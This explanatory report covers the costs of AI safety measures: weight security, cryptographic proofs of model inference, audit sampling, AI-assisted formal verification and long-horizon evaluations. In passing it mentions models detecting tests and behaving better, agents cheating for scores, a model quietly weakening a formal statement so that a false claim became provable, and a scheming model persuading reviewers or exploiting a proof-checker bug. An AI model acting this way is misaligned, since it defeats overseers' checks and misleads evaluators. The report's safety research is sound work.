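Public money could pay for the buildings and equipment. Nevo proposes data centres that the government owns and runs in partnership with companies, much like America's national laboratories. The first would be small pilot sites that run models but don't pretrain them. Gekker and colleagues also favour public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially. Jones ran 10 million simulations of how much society should spend on reducing AI risk in general, and the best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. That would be roughly $2.4 trillion a year for the United States, far more than SL5 data centres would cost. In about a third of the simulations, though, the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending didn't reduce it.

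A subsidy wouldn't give researchers back the time they lose to security procedures. Under the task force's approach, developers prepare now and accept the restrictions only when a model becomes dangerous enough to need them. This postpones much of the burden, but the developer has to recognise the danger at least six months ahead, and switching to SL5 won't protect weights that somebody has already stolen.

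### Money, time or missing technology

The obstacle differs from one part of SL5 to another. The judgements in this table follow mostly from the task force's draft.

| Part of SL5 | Main obstacle in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Heavy traffic from public products |
| Two-person approval | Delays to daily work |
| Isolated networks | Slower research, and possibly no training across sites |
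| Guarded sites | Money and construction time |
| Vetted staff | Powers that private companies lack |
| Tamper-resistant AI chips | Years of development |
| Screening of incoming data | No method that works well enough |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to solve. A state could hide an attack in outside text or code that a developer uses to train its models. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to hold this data in a separate area and screen it, but they concede that the best methods available won't stop a sophisticated attacker.

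So no developer could simply buy SL5 in 2026 at any price. The full package does not yet work well enough, but data limits and two-person approval do, and developers could use them long before the rest. More money would still help, because chip makers won't design the hardware until a buyer commits. Six weeks may be enough to tighten permissions and network limits, but a developer that wants SL5 chips for a model in 2029 has to order them years earlier, before it knows whether the model will be dangerous enough to need them.

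## How close are cryptographic proofs of AI computations to routine use?

Someone who sends a prompt to an AI company can't tell which model wrote the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions that a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the tokens. A provider could also compress its model more than it admits. Outside evaluators similarly can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

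Governments may need similar checks. David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that each side of an agreement to restrict AI would have an incentive to cheat. The tools for checking what a data centre is computing aren't ready, so a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could go back to permitted work.

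Companies and countries will not want to hand over their model weights to show that they are honest. They could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a sceptic that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular model, with secret weights, produced a particular answer. The proof does not show that the answer is correct or that the model is safe.

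### Turning a model into equations

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that most of these proofs share. The first is a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights, which the provider publishes in advance. If the provider later used different weights, they wouldn't match the fingerprint.

The second, called sumcheck, deals with matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of products. Suppose the prover (the provider's software) claims that a sum of about a billion terms, or 2^30, equals v. It treats the terms as values of a polynomial with 30 variables, each of which is 0 or 1. It then sends the verifier a short polynomial s(x), which gives the total with the first variable left open. The verifier checks that

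s(0) + s(1) = v

and picks a random number r. The prover must now show that the sum with the first variable set to r equals s(r), which is the same kind of claim with half as many terms. After 30 rounds only one value is left, and the verifier checks it against the commitments.

A prover that lies about v has to send a false s(x). Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the prover gets away with the lie in a given round only if r is one of those points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws r from about 2^124 possible numbers, so a cheating prover has almost no chance of succeeding, even over a long series of rounds. In practice, the prover's software computes each r by hashing the proof so far, which lets anyone check the finished proof later without talking to the prover.

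Some steps in a model, such as exponentials, don't reduce neatly to addition and multiplication. The prover handles these with the third building block, a lookup. It commits to a table of all valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. To keep the weights secret, it also has to use random numbers to mask the values it reveals.

### Why the proof takes so much longer than the answer

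AI chips are fast because they do low-precision arithmetic. Proofs use exact whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, and until very recently the software that produced them left the GPU's fast matrix circuits idle. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. To prove one 4,096-token sequence through a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg's system commits to 117 billion numbers and makes 108 billion table lookups. This data doesn't all fit in the GPU's memory, so the system works through the model layer by layer and recomputes much of the data when needed.

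Exact arithmetic also reduces quality slightly. Rounding in ordinary models varies between runs, so Solberg built a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, with fixed rounding. On a standard text, this version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time, compared with 94 to 96% for two common ways of compressing the model. It scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, down from the original's 83.2%. A company would have to serve customers this slightly worse version, because the proof applies only to it.

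### Proving costs since 2024

zkLLM took about 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had processed 2,048 tokens. It was the first system to produce such proofs for a language model that large. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) cited its proving time in calling speed the biggest problem with these proofs. Processing the same tokens without a proof takes about 53 trillion operations, or a third of a second on the GPU that produced the proof, running at half its rated speed. By that estimate, the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

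*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) later proved computations by the much smaller GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had made practical proofs possible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable's benchmarks were alpha results, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. In November Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve can prove the computations of a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

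| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Proving time ÷ plain computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | one A100 GPU | 0.39 s | over 2,000 (estimate) |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core processor | about 0.7 s | not available |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | one H100 GPU | 0.019 s | not available |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one H100 GPU | 0.009 s | 72–94 |
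| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.015–0.024 s | 41–50, or about 90 against faster serving software |

The remaining gap for a single answer is therefore a factor of roughly 40 to 95, an overhead of 4,000 to 9,500%. By comparison, enclaves and answer screening can add an overhead of a few per cent or less. The gap was more than 20 times as wide in 2024. Proving time per parameter and token fell even faster, by a factor of 40 to 64 between zkLLM and Sable, but part of that came from better GPUs, which also speed up plain computing.

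The newest systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token after a passage of 1,024, so most of the tokens counted in its "tokens per second" are text that the model has read. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choices made in writing it, but it doesn't hide the model's weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends Sable for open models.

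At public rental prices, Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, while the plain computation costs about 0.13 cents. A hospital or court might pay that to settle a dispute about one answer, but few people would pay 50 times the usual price for every answer from a chatbot. Sable cannot yet prove long agent sessions, because it runs out of GPU memory on a sequence of 32,000 tokens.

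Checking a proof takes much less computation than making one. A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. That is acceptable for an auditor but impractical for someone reading a reply on a phone.

### Proofs of training

An agreement that limits how companies train models needs evidence about the training itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and changes the model at every step. Early work dealt with very simple models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkDL, which took tens of seconds to prove one training pass through a 10-million-parameter network.

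By 2026 researchers could cryptographically prove single steps of fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which took two to four minutes to prove each step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Fine-tuning of this kind is also easier to prove than full training, because it changes only a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. At the same ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost about $100 billion.

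One way around this is to prove something about the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose test inputs and proves how well a committed model does on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test, proving the parts of the computation it covers took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. But a company could still pass the test after training on forbidden data or using more computing than it declared.

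*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. A cheaper option is to save copies of the model during training and re-run some of the steps between them, which gives statistical evidence instead of a proof.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into checking that data centres run only permitted models. These checks are technically easier than checks on training, and they could support a treaty that pauses training completely. A treaty that allowed some training would need checks on training as well.

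### Re-running a random sample

Attestation from an enclave can identify the model for a few per cent of overhead, if the customer trusts the chip maker and the building's security. Another substitute is to do some of the work again. The provider records every request and answer, and an auditor picks a random sample, re-runs it and compares the results. If the auditor re-runs a fraction f of the answers and the provider has altered m of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

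1 − (1 − f)^m

Suppose a provider alters 1,000 of a million answers and an auditor re-runs a random 1% of the million. The chance that the auditor misses all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The re-runs add 1% to the computing bill, while proving every answer at FlashProve's speed would add at least 7,200%.

| Altered answers in a million | Chance of catching at least one with 1% re-run |
|---|---|
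| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Checking a sample of answers works well against a provider that cheats to save money, because the provider must cheat often to save much. It is very unlikely to catch an attacker who changes one answer to plant a flaw in one customer's code. It also detects cheating only after the fact, so it is a deterrent only if getting caught has serious consequences.

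The calculation assumes that the records are complete. Re-runs won't catch a provider that leaves the altered answers out of the log, although customers could catch some omissions by checking that their own answers appear in it. The problem is harder for a treaty partner, because a country could run a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre, which even full cryptographic proofs wouldn't reveal.

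The provider must also be unable to predict the sample. Otherwise, it could answer honestly only where it expected a check. It should therefore have to commit to the whole log before the auditor draws the sample.

Checking an answer by re-running it requires the model's weights, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, and the random seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of a closed model never have these. They have to trust an auditor to do the check for them. If the auditor keeps a copy of the weights, they could be stolen from the auditor as well as from the provider. If the auditor works on the provider's machines, the provider could interfere with the check.

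### When honest machines disagree

The last assumption, that an honest re-run gives the same answer, often fails because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order on a GPU often depends on how many requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then be different.

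*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how results change with the number of GPUs, the batch size and the numerical precision. Greater precision usually, but not always, made the results more stable. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) repeated the same computations on the same model and input, and 4 of 20 repeats gave different results. If one honest answer in five failed to match, the auditor's 10,000 re-runs would produce about 2,000 false alarms, and the ten or so altered answers in the sample would be very hard to find among them.

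Engineers can make the arithmetic repeatable by fixing the order of the additions. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the approach. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a slowdown of about 20% for matrix multiplication, and the results still differ between types of GPU. That paper's system, ReproFuse, makes the results of the main operations identical across GPU types. *LLM-42* instead generates text normally, checks it with a fixed order of operations, and goes back to correct any token that differs.

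Making answers repeatable can cost far more than re-running a sample of them. A provider that re-runs 1% of its answers still has to make every answer repeatable, because any of them might be sampled. The expense may be worthwhile where money depends on the result. *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes between customers and providers by re-running the computation, which requires the two results to match to the last bit.

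Auditors can instead accept small differences and look for suspicious patterns across many answers. *DiFR* predicts that they will keep needing such statistical tests, because providers use different GPUs and software. But any tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences also leaves some room for cheating. In Song's measurements on a small model, a provider that knew exactly which steps barely affect the result could have skipped 12 to 15% of the computing on 4,000-token prompts without exceeding the tolerance. On prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it could have skipped 34 to 55%, though a stricter check reduced this to 19 to 37%.

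### What would close the gap

Special hardware could help, but hardly anyone has built it for proving AI computations. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 hardware designs for speeding up proofs. Only three had been tested on machine learning, all on convolutional networks, an older type of model common in image recognition. Many designs speed up a single operation, which limits the gain. If that operation takes half the time, making it instantaneous only halves the total.

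Better proof systems have helped more so far. Newer ones use 31-bit or 64-bit numbers, where zkLLM used numbers of about 256 bits, and they can share work between answers. Sable proves four 4,096-token sequences together in 2.7 times the time it needs for one. Even after another tenfold improvement, a proof would take four to nine times as long to produce as the answer.

The quickest way to save computing is to prove only part of the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through the model. zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the lightweight method reveals some of the weights each time, and it will probably miss cheating that affects only a small part of the model.

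*Seal, Then Sample* divides the model into chunks and proves a random few of them. In one run, it proved five of 163. If a provider had tampered with a fifth of the chunks, a sample of that size would catch it about two-thirds of the time. The proof took 21 minutes, but the whole run took nearly 14 hours, almost all of it spent computing the whole-number version of the model's answer, so proving less doesn't help much while that computation is so slow.

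Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the whole-number version by checking samples of the ordinary computation against limits on rounding error. Its software can choose the samples by hashing the provider's commitments, so no auditor has to take part. But a dishonest provider can keep trying in private until the samples miss the bad computation. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and wants the overall chance of success below 2^−40. If half the computation is bad, each sampled piece has an even chance of missing it, so the proof needs at least 104 pieces. Song uses 105 in each of three groups.

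Even then, a provider could skip just under half the computation with no guarantee that anyone would notice. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. The system is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, even with fewer samples and weaker guarantees.

Auditors could also combine sampling with full proofs by requiring a provider to prove a random 0.1% of its answers. If proving an answer costs 90 times as much as producing it, this would add 9% to the provider's costs. If 1,000 of a million answers had been altered, the auditor would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, without seeing the weights. If the cheating continued at that rate for ten million answers, the chance would be 99.995%. The provider would still have to serve the whole-number version of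 its model to everyone, and the loss of quality might deter it more than the added cost.

Cheap sampling probably removes most of the demand for full proofs where both sides trust the same auditor. An AI company and a large customer could hire one, as companies do for their accounts. Rival governments may not find anyone they both trust with the weights, so they have the strongest reason to pay for proofs. They also have the greatest need for proofs of training, where the gap is still about a thousandfold for fine-tuning alone. Anthropic lists checking agreements to slow AI development as a possible use of FlashProve. However, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the work so far as "intermediate progress".

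## Can AI make formally verified software affordable?

Most safety controls depend on ordinary software, such as the virtual machine around an agent or the program that enforces its permissions, and a bug in that software can undo the control. Zero-knowledge proofs can show which model ran, but not whether the software around it is sound. Formal verification can rule out many of the bugs in that software. A person or a model writes a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, and a computer checks every step.

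Testing means running a program on some inputs and looking for errors. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, so trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. A proof covers all of them because it applies to inputs in general, as algebra does. Clark Barrett, a co-founder of the verification company &Truth, says in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that the main difference is knowing when you're done, because testers find plenty of problems but never know whether one more remains.

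Nobody has to trust whoever wrote a proof, because the program that checks it is small and mechanical. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

### What seL4 cost

The usual benchmark for the cost of verification is seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating system core) with about 8,700 lines of C. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe proofs that the C code does what its specification requires, that the compiled program matches the C, and that the kernel enforces its access rules. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and that a repeat would take less than 10.

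Excluding one-off tools, seL4 cost less than $400 a line, according to *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post from the seL4 team. That is under $3.5 million for the kernel. A similar kernel without proofs had cost between a third and half as much, so the proofs probably cost no more than about $270 a line. Trustworthy Systems compares this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for traditional high-grade security certification, which gives less assurance.

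Verification was already good value for the few buyers who needed the high assurance it provides, but everyone else did without it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes its limited use to the need for highly trained experts to write proofs by hand, one step at a time.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now produce proofs that would once have taken mathematicians years. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs (Cook, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Claude had turned the known proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

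Even checking a proof that long takes powerful hardware. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says he ran out of memory on his own computer, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

Progress on software has been less even. DafnyBench contains 782 programs with specifications, and the model has to add the hints that an automatic prover needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus had the best result when the benchmark was released, at 68%. *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

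Writing both the code and the proof is harder. On a larger benchmark, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that at least one of several models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof work, but only 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean. The models included GPT-5, so these scores are old. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the turning point for formal proof to the frontier models of late 2025.

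Models do worst when they also have to write the specification. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), 31% of 2,727 attempts at annotating C functions passed the verifier. The rate was 25% with a plain-language description of what the function should do and 40% with the most helpful formal description.

### A verified kernel in 102 days

The best evidence on cost comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), two operating-systems researchers at MIT. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. xv6 wasn't designed for verification. The proof covers the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, and it accounts for multiple processor cores and for power failures at any moment.

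The project took 102 days from the initial idea. The agents wrote about 190 lines of proof for each line of kernel code, but the researchers didn't have to read the proofs because the proof checker Rocq checked them. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, or 45 cents a line, plus rent for some cloud machines. But a subscription price is a poor measure of what the computing is worth. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca warns that such experiments may cost more later because token prices are subsidised. The surviving records show that the model wrote 235 million tokens and read 174 billion, and nearly all of the tokens it read were stored text it was rereading. At Claude Opus 5's list prices, with a 90% discount for stored text, those tokens would cost about $104,000.

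The researchers' time also cost something. If both worked full time at $300,000 a year, their labour adds about $168,000.

| Project | What the money bought | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional certification | high-grade security evaluation | $1,000 |
| seL4 | design, code and proof | under $400 |
| xv6, AI at list price | proof only | about $41 |
| xv6, AI at subscription price | proof only | about $26 |

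This is roughly a fifth to a tenth of the $200 to $270 a line that seL4's proofs may have cost, and somewhat less after adjusting for inflation, but it is still far more than 45 cents. The comparison slightly overstates the saving, because seL4's proofs address information flow, while xv6's proof doesn't show that one process can't leak data to another. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's post on verification, so he isn't an independent customer.

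Expert attention accounts for most of the remaining cost. The researchers typed about 160,000 words of prompts. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without making progress, each time because the researchers hadn't yet understood the problem they had set. They discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal.

Any change to a program can break its proof, but maintenance turned out to be quick. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times. The median update took an agent 35 minutes, and the longest took 12 hours, when the code's meaning had changed as well as its layout. Few human experts would be willing to repair thousands of lines of proof after every recompilation.

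### Other verified software

Part of the xv6 proof concerns a sandbox in which a user can run an unverified program. The theorem guarantees that the kernel stays intact and that the program changes no files except ones it inherited already open. The program can still print anything. Fonseca reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem have also proved isolation properties of a sandbox built on xv6.

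The two companies did their largest project on existing open-source code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs about 123 libraries, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. Software turned each test into a theorem that the program does not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote the proof. Claude found hundreds of real bugs, and for each one it patched the library and proved the patched version. There seems to be no published figure for the cost.

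Fonseca also describes an agent from the company Harmonic that fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers, a kind of arithmetic that much cryptography relies on. The agent also proved that a faster version gives the same results. There seems to be no AI-written proof yet for a hypervisor that cloud companies use to run agents.

### Cheap code and memory-safe languages

The price of writing code has fallen much further than the price of proving it correct. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust, with an AI bill of about $120,000, or about 15 cents a line before staff costs. At list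 prices, the AI work on the xv6 proof cost about $16 a line, roughly a hundred times as much.

Neither rewrite came with a proof, but Rust itself rules out some bugs. Rust is memory-safe, so ordinary Rust code can't read past the end of a block of memory or use memory the program has already released. Rust also stops two threads from changing the same data without coordination. The compiler catches many of these errors before the program runs, and it inserts checks that stop the program when it hits most of the others.

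Rust doesn't catch mistakes in logic, so a permission check that approves the wrong user can still compile. Low-level software also needs some code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for memory safety. Several of the xv6 bugs would probably have survived a move to Rust. One made the search program grep stop silently at a line of 1,023 bytes or more, and another could let a processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program.

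For a company whose sandbox relies on old C code, rewriting that code is still the obvious first purchase. A rewrite removes a large class of security holes for cents a line, although it may introduce new bugs.

### Proving the wrong thing

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it is of little use if the specification omits something important. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a checker would accept the proof.

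*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to the proofs about open-source libraries. A fuzz test usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so a proof that the test never crashes covers only that order. In one example, the test opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it. The proof that this never crashes is correct, but a program that uses the library as intended and reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end. Lim and colleagues instead generate tests that allow every legal sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proving that these tests never crash is harder because the proof has to cover sequences of any length.

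Models make this problem worse when they also write the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a test in which a model had to express in Lean the deliberately wrong step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model quietly declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

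Other results they cite suggest this case isn't unusual. Lean accepted 89.5% of one agent's graduate-level statements, but only 60.5% meant what they should. When frontier models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed systems, nearly all had correct syntax, but they matched the code's behaviour only about 46% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the MIT project supports their claim. Late in that project, an agent mentioned that the theorem about surviving a crash was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its factory state at every reboot. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read to the end.

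Someone therefore has to read the specification, which can be long. The xv6 theorem about what a user sees on the screen rests on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus a processor model of about 21,000 lines. That is far less than the 1.6 million lines of the full development, but still much longer and harder to read than a page of plain English. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that AI has reduced the cost of producing proofs but not, by itself, the cost of trusting them.

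Some of the checking can be automated. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) mentions checks for missing or trivially true specifications and for tricks that bypass the proof. Testing is also still useful. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in Lean's own runtime, whose correctness the proof relied on.

### Proofs and the behaviour of AI

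Some researchers see verification as a foundation for safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a proof that the AI system satisfies that specification. This approach becomes more appealing as models become more capable, because a scheming model might persuade a human reviewer or another model to approve harmful code. Persuasion doesn't work on a proof checker, though a model could exploit a bug in one, and Buzzard notes that Lean had such a bug in 2026.

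The obstacle is the lack of an accurate model of the world. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed only a model of a computer, a machine that people designed and documented. Even so, when they compared their model with three reference implementations, 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies, and the official processor model had a bug of its own. Nobody has a model nearly as good for a hospital or a power grid, let alone for the people in them.

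A language model also has no specification to check it against. A rule like "Never help anyone build a weapon" has no mathematical definition, so developers screen answers with classifiers that learn from examples. A proof about the software that runs the model would show that it multiplies the right numbers, but not whether the model's advice is dangerous.

Verification is more promising for the software around the model than for the model itself, because that software's requirements are often easy to state. A sandbox has to confine whatever runs inside it, and proving that it does so doesn't require predicting what will run.

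### Where a proof would help most

The best candidates are small programs that many users depend on and whose intended behavior can be specified exactly. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Software | Can people specify it? | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checker for agents' actions | yes | rules that are too loose |
| Virtual machine monitor | mostly | hardware flaws, and the kernel beneath it |
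| Service that releases keys to an enclave | yes | physical attacks on the chips |
| Limit on data leaving a building | yes | drives that people carry out |
| Classifier for harmful answers | no | nearly everything that matters |

The permission checker is probably the easiest. AWS already has one in Cedar, its language for access rules. Fonseca quotes Cedar's designers, who proved properties of a reference version in Lean but ran a separate Rust version in production and relied on testing to keep the two consistent. They had considered running the Lean version in production but worried that too few developers knew the language. Agents that can prove properties of Rust or compiled code directly might remove the need to choose between a language suited to proofs and one that more developers know.

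Verifying the virtual machine monitor would protect more. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with widely used programs that have fewer than 200,000 lines of code and definite plans for someone to adopt the verified version. Firecracker and KVM together have about 170,000 lines, so at $41 a line, proofs for both would cost about $7 million. The true figure could be much higher, because KVM is part of Linux and depends on the rest of it, and larger programs may cost more per line to verify.

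AWS could afford several times that $7 million. Lambda runs more than a trillion executions a month, so even spread over a single month, the cost would be less than a thousandth of a cent per execution. A company that writes its own sandbox for a few hundred customers would have to spread the same cost over far fewer tasks, so it would do better to rent a verified sandbox once somebody sells one.

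## Which safety costs rise as AI improves?

Most of the cost of verifying xv6 was the researchers' time. Several other safety costs are also mostly human work, and some grow as models improve.

### Longer tasks need longer tests

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, rates an AI agent by the length of the tasks it can finish. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work, times them, and then has the agent try it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts it will finish half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but the uncertainty was wide: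 the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 hours to 55.

To measure stronger models this way, METR needs longer tasks, and people have to do them first. If a professional charges $150 an hour and METR wants three successful attempts at each task, an 8-hour task would cost $3,600 and a 160-hour task, a month of work, would cost $72,000. A hundred month-long tasks would cost $7.2 million, not counting failed attempts.

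According to Understanding AI, time horizons double every six or seven months, so the cost of timing people on each new task would double as often. That cost may now be rising faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

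More money wouldn't solve every problem. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most work that takes people months involves colleagues. METR (2026) leaves open whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project. Testers can save labour by having agents rebuild existing software, since they can presumably compare the copy with the original. METR reports that agents reimplemented a 16,000-line codebase on one such benchmark, MirrorCode, but this approach covers only one kind of work.

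Running the tests also takes people. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model, which should take a day but usually takes one to two weeks because equipment breaks and reviewers have to check whether an agent earned its score by cheating. Models also tend to detect tests and can behave better as a result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests that highly realistic simulations might help, but METR doesn't know whether they are feasible.

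Rare failures are expensive to measure too. To be 95% sure that a model misbehaves in less than a fraction f of cases, a tester needs about

3 / f

independent trials without a single failure. That means 300 trials for a rate of 1%, and 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000. Cheaper computing helps with the trials, but someone still has to make sure the tasks are fair. METR points out that if 2% of tasks are broken, even a perfect model will score only 98%, and its estimated 99% time horizon will be zero.

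### What a laboratory trial takes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners succeed in a real laboratory, which a written test can't show. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the companies' safety classifiers (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and the graders didn't know who had used AI.

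Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

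Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours across all participants. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $450,000, not counting bonuses, staff, equipment and materials. There seems to be no published figure for the total cost.

Even this trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With the same statistical test and 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial would need about 350 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6%, but only about 25 per group if a better model raised the success rate to 40%. A developer therefore has to pay for a much larger trial to get good evidence that a model is safe than to show that it is plainly dangerous.

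The eight-week trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models. A developer that releases models every few months would have to start a new trial before the results of the previous one were published.

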